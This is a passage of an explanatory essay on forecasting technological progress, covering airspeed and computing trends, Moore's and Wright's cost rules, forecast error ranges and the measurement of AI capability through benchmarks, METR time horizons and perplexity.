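Graphics chips, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once, took this much further. A 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 could do up to 4 standard arithmetic operations per cycle, or about 15 billion a second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip, has a top clock speed of only about 2 GHz but can do almost 34,000 such operations per cycle, or 67 trillion a second. With about half the clock speed but about 8,500 times as many operations per cycle, the H100 is about 4,400 times as fast. It uses six times as much power,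 so it does roughly 700 times as many operations per unit of energy.

Not every user benefited. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, no number of processors can make the whole program more than ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. For programs that cannot be divided at all, service growth slowed when clock speeds stalled. Graphics, weather simulation and neural networks are much easier to divide among processors.

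The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, measured by the TOP500 list's standard test, is an aggregate that can be compared with the airspeed record.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | 1945–1965 | 6.5% |
| Airspeed record | 1965–1976 | 0.5% |
| Airspeed record | 1976–2026 | 0% |
| Fastest processor clock speed | 1971–2004 | 30% |
| Fastest processor clock speed | 2004–2023 | 2.5% |
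| Fastest supercomputer | 1993–2004 | 86% |
| Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2013 | 105% |
| Fastest supercomputer | 2013–2024 | 41% |

An aggregate can keep growing after one source of improvement levels off, but not necessarily at the old rate. Supercomputer performance grew slightly faster in the nine years after clock speeds stalled than in the eleven years before. Part of that growth came from buying more processors, so it overstates progress in the chips. Growth then slowed, and extrapolating the 1993 to 2004 trend would have overestimated the performance of the fastest machine in 2024 about tenfold.

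### Why computing continued and airspeed did not

Computer speed and airspeed combine technologies in different ways. A computer's speed is the product of its clock speed, the operations each processor does per cycle and the number of processors. When clock speed stalled, the other factors could still grow, and engineers kept the gains they had already made. Airspeed depends on replacement, so a new engine has to power an aircraft faster than the SR-71 to raise the record. Combining it with an older engine does not multiply their speeds.

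Physical limits also left more room for growth in computing than in aircraft speed. Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds levelled off, so engineers could use the extra ones for more processors. In air of a given density, drag rises with the square of speed and the power needed to overcome it with the cube, so doubling an aircraft's speed takes about eight times the power. Near the speed of sound, drag rises even more sharply, as in Ayres's example. Flying higher, in thinner air, reduces drag, but at three times the speed of sound the air heats an aircraft's skin enough to weaken aluminium, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium.

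Cost added to the difference between computing and aviation. By 2004, computer makers were selling well over 100 million personal computers a year and gamers were already buying graphics chips in large numbers, so manufacturers could spread the cost of each new design over a huge market. Lockheed, by contrast, built only 32 SR-71s. A faster airliner would have needed new engines, and probably hydrogen fuel at every airport it used, before airlines could sell any tickets.

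Demand for speed in the air also weakens as speed increases. A 6,000-kilometre flight takes 6 hours 40 minutes at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves 3 hours 20 minutes, doubling it again saves 1 hour 40 minutes, and a third doubling saves only 50 minutes, while the journey to the airport takes just as long. Each doubling also costs the airline more than the last. By contrast, twice as much computing can serve twice as many users or run a more detailed simulation, and people have repeatedly found new uses for computing as it became cheaper.

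A forecaster in 2004 could have seen much of this. The fastest supercomputer of 1993 already had 1,024 processors, so engineers had more than a decade of experience with parallel processing when clock speeds stalled. In 1976, by contrast, there were only proposals for a successor to the SR-71, with no obvious buyer. A successor that already works and has paying customers is therefore useful evidence for continued growth, even if it is still inferior for most purposes. The lack of one is weaker evidence against growth. No jet had yet flown when the Messerschmitt set its speed record in April 1939, but a jet held the record six years later.

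## How can an aggregate trend be extrapolated directly?

The forecasters who drew envelope curves in the 1960s could not estimate how large the error from extending them was likely to be. Researchers have since collected long records of technologies' performance and cost, and tested simple rules for extrapolating the trends. Because these rules apply to the trend itself, a forecaster does not have to estimate the current technology's ceiling or guess what will replace it, but does have to assume that whatever produced the trend will continue.

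### Measuring functions instead of devices

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) classified technologies by what they do (such as store, transport or transform) and what they do it to (matter, energy or information). A book and a magnetic disk both store information, for example. For each function, they chose measures that divide something users want by something they give up for it, such as watt-hours of stored energy per kilogram of battery, or calculations per second per dollar. They then took the highest value any device had reached in each period and fitted an exponential to those values, in most cases over more than 100 years. The 2008 paper covers energy, and a 2006 paper covers information.

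The table gives the annual growth rates they found. The figures for energy storage and transformation in the fourth column are per kilogram, and the energy transport figure is for power multiplied by distance.

| Function | Information | Information, per dollar | Energy | Energy, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 21% | 26% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Transport | 19% | 19% | 13.2% | 4.3% |
| Transformation | 37% | 31% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

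At these rates, the best computing speed doubles about every two years and the best energy storage per kilogram about every 25. The trends mostly continued when one technology replaced another. For example, when the performance of alternating-current power lines showed signs of levelling off, high-voltage direct-current lines continued the trend with no visible break. Koh and Magee could not tell whether the old lines levelled off first or whether engineers stopped improving them because the new ones had arrived.

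In energy transport, the capability of the best power lines improved by 13.2% a year, but capability per dollar improved by only 4.3% a year, because longer lines at higher voltages cost more to build. The second figure is rough because Koh and Magee had to estimate many of the construction costs.

Koh and Magee attribute exponential progress to the accumulation of knowledge. Each improvement builds on what engineers already know, so the gains grow in proportion to the level already reached. This works across a change of technology only if the old knowledge is useful for the new one and companies keep paying for the research. Koh and Magee also considered whether such trends are self-fulfilling, since chip makers have long planned around an expected rate of progress. They reject this as a general explanation because many of the trends ran for decades before anyone noticed them.

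They also argue that S-curves describe how technologies spread but not how capability improves. The evidence for this is weaker. For energy, they compared the exponential only with a straight line, not with an S-curve. One of their 14 measures also looks saturated. The power that engines deliver per dollar grew by an average of 6.4% a year between 1896 and 2002, but there was very little progress in the last 60 years of that period. A forecaster who extended the average would have relied on progress that had mostly ended by the 1940s.

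The growth rate of an aggregate can also rise. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the six information series and rejected a constant growth rate for all of them, finding that doubling times had shortened. In one curve that fitted well, the doubling time shrinks to zero at a finite date, when performance would be infinite, so that trend must break before then. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted about as well. The candidate curves nearly coincide over the years with data but diverge greatly afterwards, so a good fit helps little in choosing between them. The data end in 2004, and growth in the speed of the fastest supercomputer has slowed since 2013.

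### Moore's rule and Wright's rule

Most tests of extrapolation use cost, because researchers can compare it across very different products. Two rules dominate. Moore's rule generalises a prediction by Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. It has cost falling by a constant percentage per year:

cost = B · exp(−a·t)

Wright's rule comes from a 1936 study of aircraft by Theodore Wright. It has cost falling by a constant percentage with each doubling of x, the total number of units ever produced:

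cost = B · x^(−w)

B is a constant in both formulas, and a and w set the speed of improvement. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 20%.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these rules with four others. They used 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They ran hindcasts from each date in the records to every later year, which gave 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's rule was the most accurate, but Moore's was only slightly worse. With either rule, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

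Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A more complicated rule, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The near-tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal proposed in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, cost falls at the rate w·g under Wright's rule, which is Moore's rule with a = w·g. Production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies. With w at 0.32 and g at 0.31 a year, cost falls by about 10% a year under both rules.

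Wright's rule and Moore's rule give different forecasts when production growth slows, as it does near the top of a diffusion curve. If growth in cumulative production slows to 5% a year, cost falls by only 1.6% a year under Wright's rule but still falls by 10% under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues' data included few technologies with shrinking production, so their test is weak evidence about what happens when growth slows. Averaging the two forecasts would not reduce the error much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), by Lafond and colleagues, found that when one rule's forecast is too high or too low, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

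The difference also matters for policy, because only Wright's rule implies that buying more of a product makes it cheaper sooner. Cause and effect are hard to separate in ordinary data, since low prices also lead people to buy more. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025), a review of a decade of research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, cites a 2022 study that used the Second World War as a natural experiment. Governments then ordered huge quantities of weapons for reasons that had little to do with price. The study attributed the fall in costs about equally to accumulated experience and to the passage of time, so each rule seems to explain about half of the decline.

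### How wide should the range be?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain a forecast from Moore's rule should be. They modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Every year, y changes by the drift μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock n(t) with a standard deviation of K. This K is unrelated to the steepness k of a logistic curve. Shocks last, so if a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher level.

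The more traditional method fits a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and assumes that cost will return to that line. Nagy and colleagues used this method in 2013 to forecast the cost of solar power, which had recently risen above its trend. Their forecast dropped sharply in the first year only because the line was below the latest observation.

With a random walk, the forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average rate of past changes. It can go wrong in two ways. Over h years, h new shocks accumulate, which contributes a variance of K²·h. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m past changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m, and its error grows in proportion to h. This contributes K²·h²/m. If the shocks are independent, the total is:

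forecast variance = K²(h + h²/m)

The two parts are equal when h equals m, which means the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the true trend adds more error than future shocks do.

Suppose the drift is −0.10 a year and K is 0.15, which are Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar modules, and the forecaster has 20 past changes. The central forecast for ten years ahead is exp(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20), or about 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, or 1.14 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 3.1. The range therefore runs from 12% to 115% of today's cost. There is about a 4% chance that the technology will be no cheaper in ten years than it is today.

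Real shocks are not independent. A bad year tends to follow another bad year, partly because published annual costs are averages over the year, which smears a shock across two observations. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock repeat in the following year. The variance becomes:

K² · [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(h + h²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

They chose a θ of 0.63, which nearly doubles the variance over long horizons. The table uses the same drift, K and m as the example, and each range assumes that the forecaster knows K exactly.

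| Years ahead | Central forecast, share of today's cost | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Factor of 1.4 either way | Factor of 1.4 either way |
| 5 | 61% | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 2.6 |
| 10 | 37% | Factor of 3.1 | Factor of 4.6 |
| 20 | 14% | Factor of 6.4 | Factor of 12 |

With correlated shocks, the chance of no improvement after ten years rises from about 4% to 10%.

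Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Across Farmer and Lafond's data, K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Computer memory chips had a drift of −0.45 and a K of 0.38. A forecast based on 20 past changes, assuming independent shocks, would put their cost after ten years at about 1% of today's, with a 95% range of a factor of 18 either way. Even the top of that range would be an 80% fall. A forecaster can therefore be confident that a fast-moving technology will improve a lot while being very unsure how much.

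The same method gives the probability that one technology will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond considered a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and was not getting cheaper on average. If solar's cost falls 10% a year, closing the threefold gap takes ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years, so the probability that solar is cheaper reaches 50% in 2024. More noise in the competitor's cost moves the probability closer to 50% before and after 2024, but does not change the year when it reaches 50%.

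### How the forecasts performed

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including chemicals, household appliances and computer hardware. They used only the five most recent changes for each forecast, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. To combine errors from technologies as different as milk and DNA sequencing, they divided each error by that technology's estimated K.

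The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. With θ at 0.63, the model matched both the size of the errors and their distribution. Longer records, up to 16 past changes, improved accuracy by about as much as they should if each technology's drift stays constant. This is good evidence that cost trends are usually stable enough to extrapolate, and that forecasters can estimate the size of their errors in advance.

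Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors, but their direct estimates of θ for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The higher value may partly compensate for something the model leaves out, such as gradual changes in drift. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

In Sood and colleagues' hindcasts, a forecast of no change beat an exponential over five years. They tracked the best product on sale, which improves in steps, while average costs move almost every year, so their finding only seems to conflict with the results above. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series also describe individual products, such as polystyrene, rather than whole services. Applying their error formula to an aggregate like the cost of light is reasonable, but their hindcasts do not directly test that use.

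A forecast for solar modules, based on 33 past price changes, was that the price would keep falling about 10% a year from its 2013 level of $0.82 per watt. The forecast included a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

### When extrapolation fails

Technologies that stopped improving are less likely to end up in the data. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. They disclosed this, and they aimed to study technologies that improve. But they used the whole record to choose which to remove, and a forecaster at the time would not have had that record. Their error ranges are therefore probably too narrow for someone who picks a promising technology today without knowing whether its cost will fall, as solar power's did, or rise, as nuclear power's did.

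Measuring a function rather than a device reduces this problem, because the series continues when a device falls out of use. But the choice of function can bring the problem back. Koh and Magee's 14 measures cover energy and information but not the transport of matter, where the airspeed record has not been broken for 50 years.

The trend also depends on which devices they count. They left fuel out of the energy storage series, although they note that it stores energy far better than any battery. The best battery in their data held 190 watt-hours per kilogram, while petrol holds about 12,000. If they had included petrol, the best available value would have been almost flat for the whole period instead of growing steadily by 2.8% a year. Their series is useful for forecasting batteries, but it doesn't show how the best way to store energy has changed over time.

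A trend can also change because the regime behind it changes. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) estimated that computing performance improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and by a factor of between 1 trillion and 5 trillion over the twentieth century, nearly all of it from the war onwards. A forecaster in 1940 who extended the previous century's trend would have expected about a fourfold improvement by 2000, but the actual improvement was at least 100 billion-fold. Koh and Magee's data contain a smaller break of the same kind. Mechanical power transmission, such as by ropes and shafts, improved by 0.7% a year, compared with 13.2% for electricity.

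Farmer and Lafond's data include several breaks, which are reflected in their hindcast errors, so their ranges already allow for breaks of ordinary size. But no range based on those data would cover a break like the one in computing. Breaks can also affect many technologies at once. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), cited in Lafond's review, compared energy cost forecasts from experts with those from rules like Moore's and Wright's, and found that both had underestimated progress in almost every technology. Pooling many technologies gives little protection against a shared change, such as a wave of new energy policies.

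A forecaster can use only recent data, which makes the forecast adapt faster after a break but widens its range. In the ten-year example with independent shocks, using 5 past changes instead of 20 doubles the variance, because the h²/m term rises from 5 to 20. A forecaster can also fit a separate trend on each side of the break, but as Nagy and colleagues pointed out in 2011, someone who accepts two trends has no reason to rule out a third.

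Finally, the measure can stop reflecting how fast the service improves. Koh and Magee suggest that engines appeared to stall in power per dollar because buyers and regulators began to demand fuel economy, less noise and cleaner exhaust, which all add to the cost. Engines kept improving in ways the measure leaves out. Conversely, extending the steep decline in solar module prices would overstate how quickly solar electricity gets cheaper, because a household needs a complete system, and the costs of installation and other equipment fell more slowly.

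Changes in quality cause a similar problem. Farmer and Lafond count a television as one unit whether it was made at the start or the end of the series. Televisions improved enormously over that period, so the figures understate progress, but correcting for this would have meant discarding most of the data. INET Oxford now plans to collect comparable records of how AI's performance improves and how fast its use spreads. A consistent unit will be harder to find for AI than for televisions, because the tasks people give to AI change as it improves. Indices that combine many benchmarks are an attempt to deal with this.

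## How can AI capability be measured when every test saturates?

AI models outgrow most of their tests within a few years, and some within months. One of the best-known tests is MMLU, which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's scores rose from 32.4% for GPT-2 (guessing would get 25%) to 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much more than 93% without cheating, and AI companies have stopped reporting their scores.

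Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best scores are too close to the maximum to rise much. GPT-4 beat GPT-3 by 42.5 points on MMLU, while GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 1.5. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to these scores would find the ceiling of the test rather than a ceiling on AI capability.

### Why steady progress looks like an S-curve

Suppose that a single number, C, describes a model's ability, and another number, D, describes a benchmark's difficulty. A simple formula for the model's score is

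score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is again the logistic function. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises around that point.

In this example, the best model's ability rises by 1 every year. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and the hard one 7, and both have a slope of 1.5.

| Year | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
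|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 7 | 7 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 9 | 9 | 99.99% | 95% |

Ability rose at a constant rate between years 5 and 7, but judging by the easy benchmark, progress almost stopped, and judging by the hard one, there was a sudden breakthrough.

A benchmark also measures ability much less precisely when scores are near 0% or 100%. If chance on individual questions is the only source of error, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 1/(α√(n·p(1 − p))), where α is the slope, n is the number of questions and p is the score. With 200 questions and a slope of 1.5, the standard error is 0.09 for a model that scores 50% and 0.47 for one that scores 99%. If ability rises by one unit a year, those errors equal about one month and almost six months of progress.

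### Joining benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this formula to place models from different years on one scale. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Their method can compare two models that share no benchmark, provided that other models connect them. Suppose researchers have these scores:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
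|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | – | 73% |

If both slopes are 1, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives the difference between ability and difficulty directly. The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0. The old model's 27% puts it 1 unit below, at −1.
2. The middle model's 88% on the easy benchmark puts it at 2.
3. The middle model's 12% on the hard benchmark puts it 2 units below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 4.
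4. The new model's 73% puts it 1 unit above the hard benchmark, at 5.

The new model is 6 units ahead of the old one. Neither benchmark alone could have measured this gap well, because the formula predicts scores of 99.3% for the new model on the easy benchmark and 0.7% for the old model on the hard one.

The result depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2 instead of 1, the same scores would give a gap of only 4.5. One connecting model is not enough to estimate a slope, so the method needs many models with overlapping results. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on more than three benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit uses no release dates or compute data, so it does not assume any trend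 in abilities over time.

On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median estimate of yearly progress barely changed, at 0.54 units compared with 0.55. They also checked whether AI companies had tuned their models to well-known tests. Abilities came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which companies publish their own scores than on others, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large.

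The index's main weakness is that it assumes one number can describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models show the reverse. A company that improved only its models' coding would therefore gain more on the index if it contained more coding tests. The weights also depend arbitrarily on how benchmarks are divided, because splitting one into two similar halves doubles its influence. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain, and probably too high, because most models still score close to zero on them.

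A subtler problem is that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower range of difficulty than older ones, the same improvement in ability raises scores more. The slopes are meant to correct for this, but they do so reliably only if scores on every benchmark follow the same logistic shape.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses larger numbers. GPT-5 scores 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The zero point is arbitrary on both versions, so a model that scores 154 is not 3% more capable than one that scores 150. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which can include its unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,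 an outside assessment of the company's research in November 2026 used the AECI to measure how fast its models were improving.

### Measuring ability in human working time

The index has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what a model with a score of 160 could do. METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic, developed a measure that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

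METR pays professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. It then runs each model on every task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, a reflects the model's ability, and b is how much the log-odds of success fall each time t doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero, which is t = 2^(a/b).

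Suppose b is 0.6 and the horizon is two hours. The curve then predicts 77% success on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success, is only about 24 minutes. These success rates are averages over very different tasks. For example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

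The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. Version 1.1 of the suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates instead. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long ones. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample, and that the tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard.

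Errors in the human times affect the horizon a lot and its growth rate less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but the available data do not allow a test of this.

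### When models outgrow the longest tasks

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon to estimate it, including many that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of long tasks. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The results also became more sensitive to details of the analysis. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

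The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that models had outgrown the suite only at a 50% success rate, and that a stricter standard would leave plenty of room. He is right if the standard is 80%. With a b of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 3 hours, well within the suite's range. But on the same curve, its 99% horizon is less than 5 minutes. METR says that measuring 99% reliability would take many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

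METR's latest version, from November 2026, extends the suite instead. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the update, adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

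Longer tasks extend the range a test can measure but create other problems. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on one task is expensive, so researchers have to estimate more of the human times. People must also judge open-ended work, which is slower and less consistent than scoring it with a program. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that human time will keep the same relationship to difficulty for tasks longer than those in the old suite, which took people up to about 30 hours.

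They found that the relationship already varies within that suite. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models in the data, and the curve predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

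### Is there a right scale?

Ho and colleagues compared their abilities with METR's time horizons and found that this formula fitted well:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

The table shows the same progress on three scales. Ability rises by 0.55 a year, and the benchmark has a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4.

| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 25 seconds | 1% |
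| 1 | 1.55 | 3 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 24 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 3.20 | 23 hours | 99% |

In the fourth year, progress is steady on the ability scale, faster than ever in hours and almost finished on the benchmark. Conversely, if the time horizon grew from 2 hours to 4, 6 and 8 in successive years, growth would be steady in hours, but ability would rise by 0.19, then 0.11, then 0.08, which looks like a plateau. A forecast that AI will plateau therefore can't be checked until the forecaster names the unit. Only a complete stop looks the same on every scale, provided the tests still have room for higher scores.

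There is a good case that none of these scales is the true one. The spacing on the ability scale depends on assuming that scores follow a logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. If scores instead followed a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first rise would count for about 1.5 times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. If each benchmark could have a curve of any shape, the scores would show which models are better but not by how much.

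Hours are a real unit, but they may not measure ability. The time people need may rise exponentially as tasks get harder, so exponential growth in the time horizon could partly reflect that relationship. Treating hours as ability also gives odd results. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6 at about 12, so that one upgrade would count as a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

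Nguyen and Fithian used a statistical model to estimate both an ability and a time horizon for each AI model. The abilities, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons more closely than their improved horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore be closer to an ability index with hours marked on its axis than to a precise measurement of task length.

A capability scale can be useful without being the true one, and we can judge it by what it predicts. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula for time horizons to about 60% of the models and tested it on the others. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62%. Combining benchmarks therefore adds information. But the ability scale and time horizons both rely heavily on technical tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other kinds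 of work.

The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found a weak relationship for questions about videos and for a broad range of economically useful tasks. An hour-based forecast is useful for estimating how large a programming job a model could take on. The index is better for predicting how the next model will score on existing tests, but neither measures how much useful work people get from AI.

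### Perplexity and the problem of measuring one technique

The choice of measure became a policy question in late 2026, as AI companies discussed how to slow development. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only with adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

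Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word (or part of a word) that comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model assigns three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

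This measure avoids several problems with benchmarks. It needs no human testers, any large collection of unseen text will do, and it improves smoothly instead of jumping when a model masters a type of question. It still has a lowest possible value, because nobody can predict every word a person will write, and that value is unknown.

The larger problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pretraining teaches it to do. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model gains by working through a problem before it answers. Clock speed likewise missed gains in computing after 2004.

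Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which would let them keep increasing capability while staying within the limit.

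Kaplan's objection is convincing: a measure tied to one technique makes a poor limit on overall capability. But such a measure can still be useful to a forecaster, because it tracks that technique separately. If perplexity stopped improving while the time horizon kept growing, that would suggest that pretraining had levelled off and other techniques had taken over.

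## Is AI capability growth slowing, steady or speeding up?

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR reported that the time horizon of the best AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons explained 98% of their variation. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

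The 98% is less conclusive than it sounds. A series that doubles every seven months grows about 1,250-fold in six years, and almost any steadily rising curve explains most of the variation in a series that grows so much. A slowdown in the final year would barely lower the 98%.

### An S-curve through the same data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a single logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had set a new record on release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so on this curve the yearly gain peaked eight months before they published. METR had also tried an S-curve but put the inflection point far in the future.

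Their second model splits capability into two parts:

horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and reasoning is zero for models that don't have it. The constant γ1 sets the scale, and γ2 sets how much reasoning can add. If γ2 is 4, for example, fully developed reasoning makes the horizon five times as long. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues interpret this to mean that base ability slowed because larger training runs became too expensive, and that reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, kept the total growing.

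Both dates are uncertain. The last model in the data that clearly lacks reasoning is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month before the base curve's inflection point. Nearly every later model combines a newer base with newer reasoning, so it is hard to tell which produced a gain. The reasoning curve depends on about seven models, and the newest came out more than six months before that curve's inflection point. Ceiling estimates based on data from that early in a curve tend to be too low.

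Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error on the horizons. The square root of that error is easier to interpret because it is in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root | What the fitting method optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes | Squared error in the horizon |
| Base and reasoning, logistic | 204 | 14 minutes | Predicted success on each task |
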